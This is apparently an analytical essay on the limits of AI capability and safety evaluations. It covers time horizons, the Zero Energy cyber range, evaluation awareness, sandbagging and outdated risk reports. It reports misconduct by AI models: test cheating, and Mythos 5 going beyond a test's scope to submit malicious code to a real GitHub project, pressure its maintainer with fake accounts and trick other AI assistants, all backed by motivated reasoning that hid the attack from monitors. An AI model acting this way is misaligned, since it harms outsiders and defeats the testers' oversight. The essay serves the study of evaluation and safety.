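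METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the time horizon. Both suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best models of the time. If those models were well short of automating AI research, so was Sol, and METR had evidence that they were. Earlier in 2026, it had studied the internal models of four developers and found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgement. METR had reasoned similarly about an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it set an upper limit based on experience with previous systems and the fairly steady growth of time horizons.

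OpenAI supplied the other scores, and Sol may have cheated on those tests as well. Cheating would have made Sol look stronger than it was, so this possibility doesn't weaken a claim that Sol was below the threshold. Poor elicitation would weaken such a claim, because it makes a model look weaker than it is.

Relying on a trend is a more serious problem. People test new models partly to find out whether one has broken from the trend, and an argument that assumes it has not cannot show whether it has. The trend may also have been changing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's later finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a horizon's doubling time fell from four months to two, it would grow sixteenfold in eight months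 instead of fourfold. The measured trend also depends on test conditions. AISI found that time horizons in hacking appeared to grow about 60 per cent more steeply over the past year with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

How much this matters depends on how far the best models were from the threshold, and later evidence suggests they were far from it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, according to OpenAI's internal figures, agents were completing 46 per cent of such tasks without human help by October 2026, months after METR's evaluation, up from 23 per cent in March. They still struggled to plan experiments and judge results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR tested newer models that November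 by having them design AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He calculates that agents inside OpenAI reach 80 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and those inside Google on tasks of about nine minutes. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and he compares both figures with extrapolated horizons, so the size of the overstatement is uncertain. Even so, a measured horizon may be a lower bound only for tidy, self-contained tasks. A model that solves those may fail at shorter tasks in an office, where instructions are vague and much depends on earlier conversations.

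METR's inference therefore seems sound for its broad claim. Sol would have had to be far ahead of its rivals to automate AI research, and METR saw no sign of a gap that large. The same evidence could not have settled a finer question, such as whether Sol made researchers one and a half times or twice as productive. Most of the confidence had to come from outside the test, as Littlewood and Strigini found with aircraft software.

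Confidence in the evaluation's conclusions also had to come partly from trust in METR. OpenAI reviewed the evaluation before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What Zero Energy settled

A success can show that a model is able to do a task, while a failure leaves open whether it can. In December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security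 Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find, as it had in its earlier ranges.

The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without hints from AISI. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Under the limit of 2.5 million tokens that AISI had used in earlier work, both Astra models would almost certainly have scored zero.

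Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this network. They rule out a success rate below about 78 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the same arithmetic that gives the rule of three. But because all 12 runs attacked the same network, they are a sample of one for estimating how many company networks the model could break into.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

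- AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public versions of the models have.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, which AISI had not intended.

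Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI explaining that the models still had no login credentials but began from a position of "assumed compromise". Zero Energy therefore shows what the models can do once they can reach a company's internal systems, but very little about whether they could gain that access themselves. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

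Other conditions made the task harder, or at least less like an ordinary break-in. The models had no internet access and no human help. The network had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that many organisations keep running. The NCSC thinks the network may have been more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

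The lack of defenders is probably the most important gap. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a range of separate skills in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and 52 per cent on evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94 and 51 per cent. With no defenders, Zero Energy required little evasion, the one of these two skills in which the new model had hardly improved. Irregular also reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Irregular's finding was only a lower bound on the model's ability.

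Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That opinion draws on the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many networks are protected, which tests on a cyber range cannot provide.

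Zero Energy bears directly on a capability threshold, OpenAI's Critical level for cyber security. One way a model can reach that level is to devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule this level out. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI considers its findings to support a Critical rating for both Astra models. The setup error leaves some doubt about "from start to finish", but the other parts of the definition fit what the models did. AISI could cite attacks that had taken place, whereas METR had to rely on evidence from outside its own test to argue that Sol was below a threshold.

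AISI regards even this result as a minimum. It said a larger computing budget, a better scaffold or a human guide could improve on it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as saying that the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it had published.

### When a model passes every task

A test can help set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. In the time-horizon formula, failures on long tasks keep h down. If a model passes every task, a larger h always fits the results better, and the estimate has no ceiling. Testers call such a test saturated. A suite can become unreliable before that point, when only a few hard tasks are left. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest problems in METR's suite. The model was clearly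 better than its predecessors, but nobody could say by how much.

By February 2026 METR (2026) considered its enlarged suite nearly saturated. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber ranges were also becoming saturated. In May AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had solved one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt.

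A full score can also hide how narrow a test is. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included some of the older ones. If it did, the 100 per cent also exaggerates how well the model attacks flaws it has never seen.

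The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it is too weak to do harm. Low scores can support this argument, because a model that fails easy tasks, even with good tools and a large budget, probably can't do ones that are much harder. Once a model passes every task, the test is saturated and its score no longer supports the argument. Testers then need harder tasks to find the limits of its abilities. These take longer to build and cost more to run, and it is difficult to find people who will spend weeks on a task so that testers can measure how long it takes a person.

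In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and with open-ended ones that call for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the resulting horizon of the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. Models still do worse than people on the tasks that need judgement, so those tasks leave room to measure improvement. But people have to grade the answers, which is slower than automatic grading, and a low score may again reflect poor elicitation.

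## Can good behaviour in a test be trusted?

A model may be able to do harm but do none during a test. Its good behaviour suggests that it would also do no harm outside the test only if the test measures the behaviour people care about and the model acts much the same way when doing real work.

### Does the test measure what it is named after?

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. A written exam on the history of painting, for example, would have little construct validity as a test of whether people can paint. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers of AI evaluations to use two questions from a graduate-school journal club: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? In one example, biologists find less of a protein in treated cells and report that the treatment suppresses its production. But they measured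 only the amount of protein, and the cells may be making as much as ever and breaking it down faster.

There can be the same gap between a model's safety score and its actual safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. Anthropic also admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better "on a set of evals someone built".

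Many such tests count refusals. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that Anthropic objects to relying on that count alone. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score, but it offers a user in crisis no support and no direction towards human help, which Anthropic regards as a failure in itself.

Suppose a test has 100 requests for methods of self-harm and 100 messages from distressed people who need a helpful reply. Model A refuses all 200. Model B refuses 97 of the harmful requests and replies well to 98 of the distressed people. A scores higher on refusing harmful requests, 100 per cent to 97, but it fails all 100 distressed people, while B makes five mistakes in total. Comparing total mistakes also involves a value judgement, because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Some people would consider three sets of instructions for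 self-harm worse than 100 unhelpful refusals.

In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks grant applicants to count both kinds of failure and to test the product that people use, since a consumer chatbot may behave differently from the same model reached through a programming interface. Ryan reports that people often get harmful information by escalating gradually over a conversation. A model that handles the first message well may therefore fail at the fifth, and a test made up of single messages cannot find that failure, however many it includes.

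### What models say and what agents do

Questionnaires are an easy way to test a model's judgement. Testers briefly describe a situation and ask the model what it would do or whether an action would be wrong. But an agent at work has a task to finish and a long record of its own failed attempts, and it chooses its next step without anyone asking whether that step is right. Good answers are therefore evidence of good conduct only if a model's answers usually match its actions. An incident at AISI gave researchers a chance to check whether they do.

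In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and that the model ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

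Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this was a reasonable mistake. During long tasks, the software around a model periodically has it summarise its work and continue from the summary. The team took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They gave the model each version and either let it continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it direct questions.

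After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it went on attacking just as often as before. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Only a direct order greatly reduced the attacks. When the team also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Such an order would normally come in the user's or developer's instructions, where models may give it more weight, but 12 per cent is a high rate when the order is in the model's own notes.

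Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when they resumed the task, although in separate runs from the same summaries they answered that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Someone who read only Mythos 5's answers would have concluded that it understood the situation and would leave the maintainer alone. The wording of the question affected the size of the gap between answers and actions. When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

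Anthropic ran its own replays, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of runs from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Both sets of replays start partway through a task that was already going wrong, so they are better evidence of how readily a model changes course than of how often it would set out on such an attack.

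The reasons Mythos 5 gave were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common pointed to a file of instructions for Claude in the project, but a human programmer who uses Claude might well keep such a file. Another treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the actual year was 2026. The team calls this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training that could confirm this. Such reasoning also makes misconduct harder to catch. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate.

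### Newer models attacked less

AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model started with a hacking challenge, a stated target and a summary of failed attempts. The testers counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, to find out why it held back in the other runs.

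| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
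| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met obstacles or expected to, so its score partly reflects what it could do. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further, and OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did go further. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when they reached the limit on how much text the model can handle.

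Opus 5.5's zero looks more reassuring, because the model mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. But like the other Anthropic models released after Mythos 5, it raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its conduct more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. AISI says it cannot tell whether the newer models attacked less because they were better behaved or better at noticing such tests.

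AISI distinguishes this suspicion from the belief that the surroundings are simulated, because the two can bias a result in opposite directions. A model that thinks the network and the people on it are fake may attack because nobody would be hurt, and the test will overstate the danger. If the model thinks testers are watching its behaviour, it may hold back, and the test will understate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may overstate its rate in real work.

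But a model can do harm even when it believes its target is fake. In July, Mythos 5 wrongly believed that the maintainer was fake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. AISI therefore recommends that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

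### Why a thousand tests may tell little more than one

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It affects the evidence even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone. A model may have learned to take more care in scenes with a moral dilemma and an obvious temptation than in ordinary work.

A model might behave well in every test it recognises but misbehave in 90 per cent of the tests it mistakes for real work. If it has a one-in-two chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, it passes each with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. It would pass ten in a row only about once in 400 attempts, so ten clean results would be strong evidence that a model is not of this kind.

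Tests from the same workshop tend to share the same giveaways, though. Suppose there is an even chance that the model recognises all of them and an even chance that it recognises none. It still passes a single test with probability 0.55. The probability that it passes 1,000 is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1^1000

or almost exactly one half. If a well-behaved model always passes, one clean result multiplies the odds that the model is the bad kind by 0.55, and 1,000 clean results multiply them by 0.5. Someone who started at even odds would put the chance of the bad kind at 35 per cent after one test and 33 per cent after 1,000. As with families of near-identical prompts, perfectly correlated trials count as one.

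A few convincing tests would help much more than a larger number of obvious ones. If ten of the 1,000 were realistic enough to pass for real work, this model would almost certainly misbehave in at least one. But a model that misbehaved in only one of every 100 unrecognised tests would still behave well in all ten about 90 per cent of the time.

Low capability scores have a similar weakness, because a model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers two motives possible. The model may be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it may have a misaligned aim, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. Sandbagging cannot explain a high score, so it casts no doubt on AISI's finding that both Astra models broke into the Zero Energy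 network.

The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic checked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in February 2026. Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and had a model look for sandbagging or refusals. The check depends heavily on a sandbagging model revealing what it is doing in its visible reasoning. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it, but thezvi doubts that this will remain true of the most capable models. If a model mentioned its sandbagging in 1 per cent of transcripts, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten examples, but a larger sample would not help if the model never mentioned it.

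### How often models recognise a test

Estimates of how often a model recognises a test depend on how researchers check. Mythos 5 raised the possibility, unprompted, that it was in an alignment test, which examines whether a model acts as intended and within its limits, in 2 per cent of AISI's scenarios. When AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but a low rate of unprompted remarks is still weak evidence that a model has not noticed the test.

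Anthropic also looks inside its models for awareness of being tested. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an automated investigator examines each transcript of Anthropic's behavioural audit with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model then gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 had such scores in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

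These percentages cannot be compared with AISI's 2 per cent, which came from different tests and counted only what the model wrote. They also do not show how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, which would be the most useful thing to know. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of the direction or size of that change. If a model recognised every test but behaved no differently, its test results would still be a good guide to its conduct elsewhere.

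Apollo Research found a change in the other direction for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had made its capability so hard to measure. Sol said it was in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may have noticed less often that it was being tested, or it may have noticed and not said so. OpenAI acknowledged the second possibility in its system card.

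AISI's results make it harder to believe that Sol was simply less observant. In its scenarios, suspicion of a simulation rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, and in 24 per cent of runs Sol stated that its tool results were fabricated. But the two groups used different tests, and Sol could have become better at spotting fabricated tool results while becoming worse at spotting tests of character.

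Awareness of being tested does not always improve behaviour, either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of metagaming, a model's reasoning about the test and what its designers want. Models that did this often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose may help to explain the gap. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. The study is evidence that not every test makes a model look better than it is, though it covers only responses to warnings, and OpenAI was studying its own products.

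### Could any result count as good news?

Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found some reassurance in that. Transformer quotes METR as calling OpenAI's detection and reporting of these tendencies "a positive sign about some of OpenAI's safety practices". A model that cheats clumsily in front of testers is probably not hiding its worst behaviour with much skill. So if the visible misconduct disappeared, the model could have improved, or it could have learned to conceal what it did.

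Testers need not treat every possible result as alarming, as an invented example shows. Before a test, people think there is a 60 per cent chance that a model behaves well, a 30 per cent chance that it misbehaves openly and a 10 per cent chance that it hides its misconduct from testers. The test records misconduct in 2 per cent of well-behaved models (false alarms), 90 per cent of those that misbehave openly and 5 per cent of those that hide their misconduct.

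| Type of model | Before the test | If the test finds misconduct | If the test finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | 60% | 4% | 82% |
| Misbehaves openly | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Conceals misconduct | 10% | 2% | 13% |

A clean result is evidence that the model generally behaves well, but also slight evidence that it is concealing misconduct. Misconduct in the test is evidence against both. METR's reasoning is therefore consistent, as long as nobody claims that misconduct and its absence are both signs of concealment.

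Whether a clean result is good news overall depends on how much more harm concealed misconduct would do than open misconduct. In this example, if a concealing model would do more than about eight times as much harm as an openly bad one, a clean result raises the expected harm, even though it also raises the chance that the model is well behaved. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could reasonably accept that conclusion, but a company worried about everyday errors in its software would not need to.

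A better test could reassure both of them. If the test caught 60 per cent of concealing models instead of 5 per cent, a clean result would lower the chance of concealment from 10 to about 6 per cent. Researchers can try to measure that detection rate with auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that neither these games nor current capability tests strongly support developers' claims that their assessments would catch a misaligned model. For example, Anthropic said it was "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk from misalignment.

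Developers can also check a model's behaviour using records of ordinary use. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had Sol reply in its place. In about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. These conversations lack many of the artificial cues of an invented test. But they contain few opportunities for rare and serious misconduct, so a low rate is better evidence about everyday behaviour than about what the model would do in an emergency.

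### The case that scheming tests overstate the danger

Much of the worry about hidden misconduct concerns scheming, which means pursuing unintended goals covertly and strategically. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI also argued that tests for scheming can make models look more dangerous than they are. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human abilities into the animals' signs. One of those researchers, Herbert Terrace, later studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had largely been copying his teachers or responding to their cues.

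Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in studies of AI: reliance on anecdote, too few control conditions, unclear theory, and a habit of describing a model's output as if it revealed human beliefs and desires. A control condition changes only the suspected cause. Suppose a model copies its own files after reading that its developer plans to shut it down. To show that it was trying to survive, testers would also have to give it the same files and instructions without the news of the shutdown. If it copied the files just as often, the news would not explain the behaviour. If the instructions had told it to reach its goal at any cost, the test might show only that the model follows instructions.

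The Mythos 5 investigation avoids some of these faults. It began with one dramatic incident, but the team varied the evidence available to the model, repeated each condition 25 times and compared several models. "Motivated reasoning" is still a human description of a pattern in text, and the team says the supposed motives are difficult to analyse. The incident was a serious failure, because Mythos 5 used means outside the scope its testers had set. But it is poor evidence of scheming, because the model was pursuing the flag they had asked for, which does not require a secret goal.

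Good controls would also help people who fear that tests understate the danger. Testers could keep a task the same, change only the signs that it is a test, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. This would give cheema the missing estimate of how test awareness affects behaviour. It would also show whether Opus 5.5's clean record in AISI's scenarios depends on the model knowing that somebody is checking.

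## How long does a test result stay valid?

A test result describes the system the testers examined. That system includes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), instructions, tools, computing budget and safeguards, as well as the people who use it. Developers change all of these, often without changing the model's name, so even a sound test result can stop applying within weeks.

### The tested system and the released one

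Outside testers need time before a release, so they often test an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training ends. Further training can add abilities and change how readily the model refuses requests or breaks rules. If the checkpoint fails a hacking task, the released model may still succeed at it. If the checkpoint misbehaves, the developer may have corrected the fault by release, or may only have made it harder to detect. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by repeating a sample of the tests on the final weights.

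New instructions can change how a model behaves even when its weights stay the same, as the order not to attack did in the replays of the Mythos 5 incident. A developer can rewrite a model's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in minutes. Good behavior under the old prompt is then only weak evidence of how the model will behave under the new one.

New tools and larger computing budgets mostly affect what a model can do. A model can therefore become more dangerous after its test without further training, because somebody builds it a better scaffold, as Naptime was for GPT-4 Turbo, or because computing gets cheaper. Low scores therefore go out of date sooner than high ones. A model that has broken into a network once will still be able to break into it next year, unless someone has repaired the network.

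Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards. A test of the bare model's hacking ability applies to both products, but a test of whether users can get past Fable's filters provides little evidence about Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, some outside organisations test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, whereas the generally released models come with classifiers, separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of the model. Those tests can show what the model can do, but not how much of that ability the public can use.

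A model's safeguards can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules. Anyone who had measured at launch how often Fable 5 blocked dangerous questions, or harmless ones, would have had to measure again after the rewrite.

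A change of users can invalidate an estimate of harm even if nothing else changes. A laboratory trial with novices is poor evidence about a state weapons programme. Developers who release a model in stages, first to approved customers and then to everyone, change the users at each stage. Users also learn from one another, and once somebody publishes a way around a filter, unskilled people can copy it.

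The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly accounts for this. Its definitions, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allow for the fact that one model may exist in many versions with different tools and safeguards. When developers assess a risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create that risk, including the most advanced, the ones with few or no safeguards and the ones in wide use. This rule is sensible, but a developer can follow it only if it knows which versions people are using and which safeguards are running on each.

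### Reading the dates on a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) had a longer delay. It relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August 2025, and the company finished the text 67 days later, on 26 October. But METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had become about twice as fast, which suggests that the delay hardly shrank when measured by progress, since a month in 2026 brought roughly as much change as two months in 2025.

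The coverage date determines which models a reader can look up. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the date, 15 July, fell before the release of Opus 5. The report does include an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says that Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company did not intend to release it. A report limited to products on sale would therefore have left out the most capable model the company was using. But Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million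 contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Anthropic's previous report, from February, argued in part that Opus 4.6 and weaker models could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that most of the tests of autonomy were already saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Mythos Preview followed in April, a jump that thezvi describes as "several release cycles big". The February conclusion may still have been true of Opus 4.6, but after about two months it no longer covered Anthropic's best model.

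Outside review lengthens the delay. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can reveal weak arguments but has little chance of revealing that a protection described in the report was not running.

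### Eleven months without filters

This happened with Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, which the company first released with its models in May 2025. According to The Next Web, citing the August report, the classifiers did not run until April 2026 on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no review mechanism received the conversations.

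Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Even an excellent test of the classifiers might not have measured how well the models were protected against attackers hired this way.

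Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent on the platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from other work. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

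This is fairly good evidence that nobody misused the platforms on a large scale, but weaker evidence against misuse by a single careful attacker. Red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of their job, so an attacker working as one would be hard to tell from the others. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378, finding no misuse among them would still be consistent with as many as 34 concerning transcripts in the whole group, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The review also depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful content.

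Anthropic published its February report while the filters were still off. It now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has since raised its rating of what the risk was in February. The February result assumed protection that was already missing when the report appeared, so the problem was not that the result had gone out of date. Retesting the model would not have revealed this, because the model was not at fault. A simpler check, comparing the number of requests that reached the models with the number the filters examined, might have revealed it. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are other, similar problems it does not know about.

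### How far a safety margin stretches

Developers do not want to repeat every test each time something changes. They can make a result stay valid longer by leaving a safety margin, which means treating a model as dangerous while its measured ability is still some way below the danger level. Signatories of the EU code must include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to allow for improvements after the assessment, poor elicitation, and safeguards that fail or that people get around. The code sets no number and requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk.

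How long a margin lasts depends on the speed of progress. If ability doubles every d months, a margin of a factor m lasts

d × log₂(m)

months. Suppose that a developer's threshold is a time horizon four times as long as the one testers measured. The developer's best model will reach it in eight months if horizons double every four months, and in four months if they double every two. If poor elicitation had hidden half of the model's ability, half the margin was gone on the day of the test, and these periods shrink to four months and two.

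The survey of Anthropic's staff had a different kind of margin. Its questions covered the next three months and allowed for modest improvements in scaffolding and tools. That is reasonable for what people might do with Opus 4.6, but it could not account for a new model. The formula for the margin also assumes steady growth, but a jump like the one to Mythos Preview can use up several months of margin in a single release.

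### Retesting by the calendar

Testers can also repeat the assessment at fixed intervals. In February, Anthropic expected to publish a new risk report every three to six months. Under the EU code, developers give regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, and they review their overall safety framework at least once a year. Any fixed interval assumes that ability will not cross a threshold between two tests. The growth that a margin must absorb in that time is 2 raised to the power of the interval divided by the doubling time:

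| Time between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if ability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 64 times |

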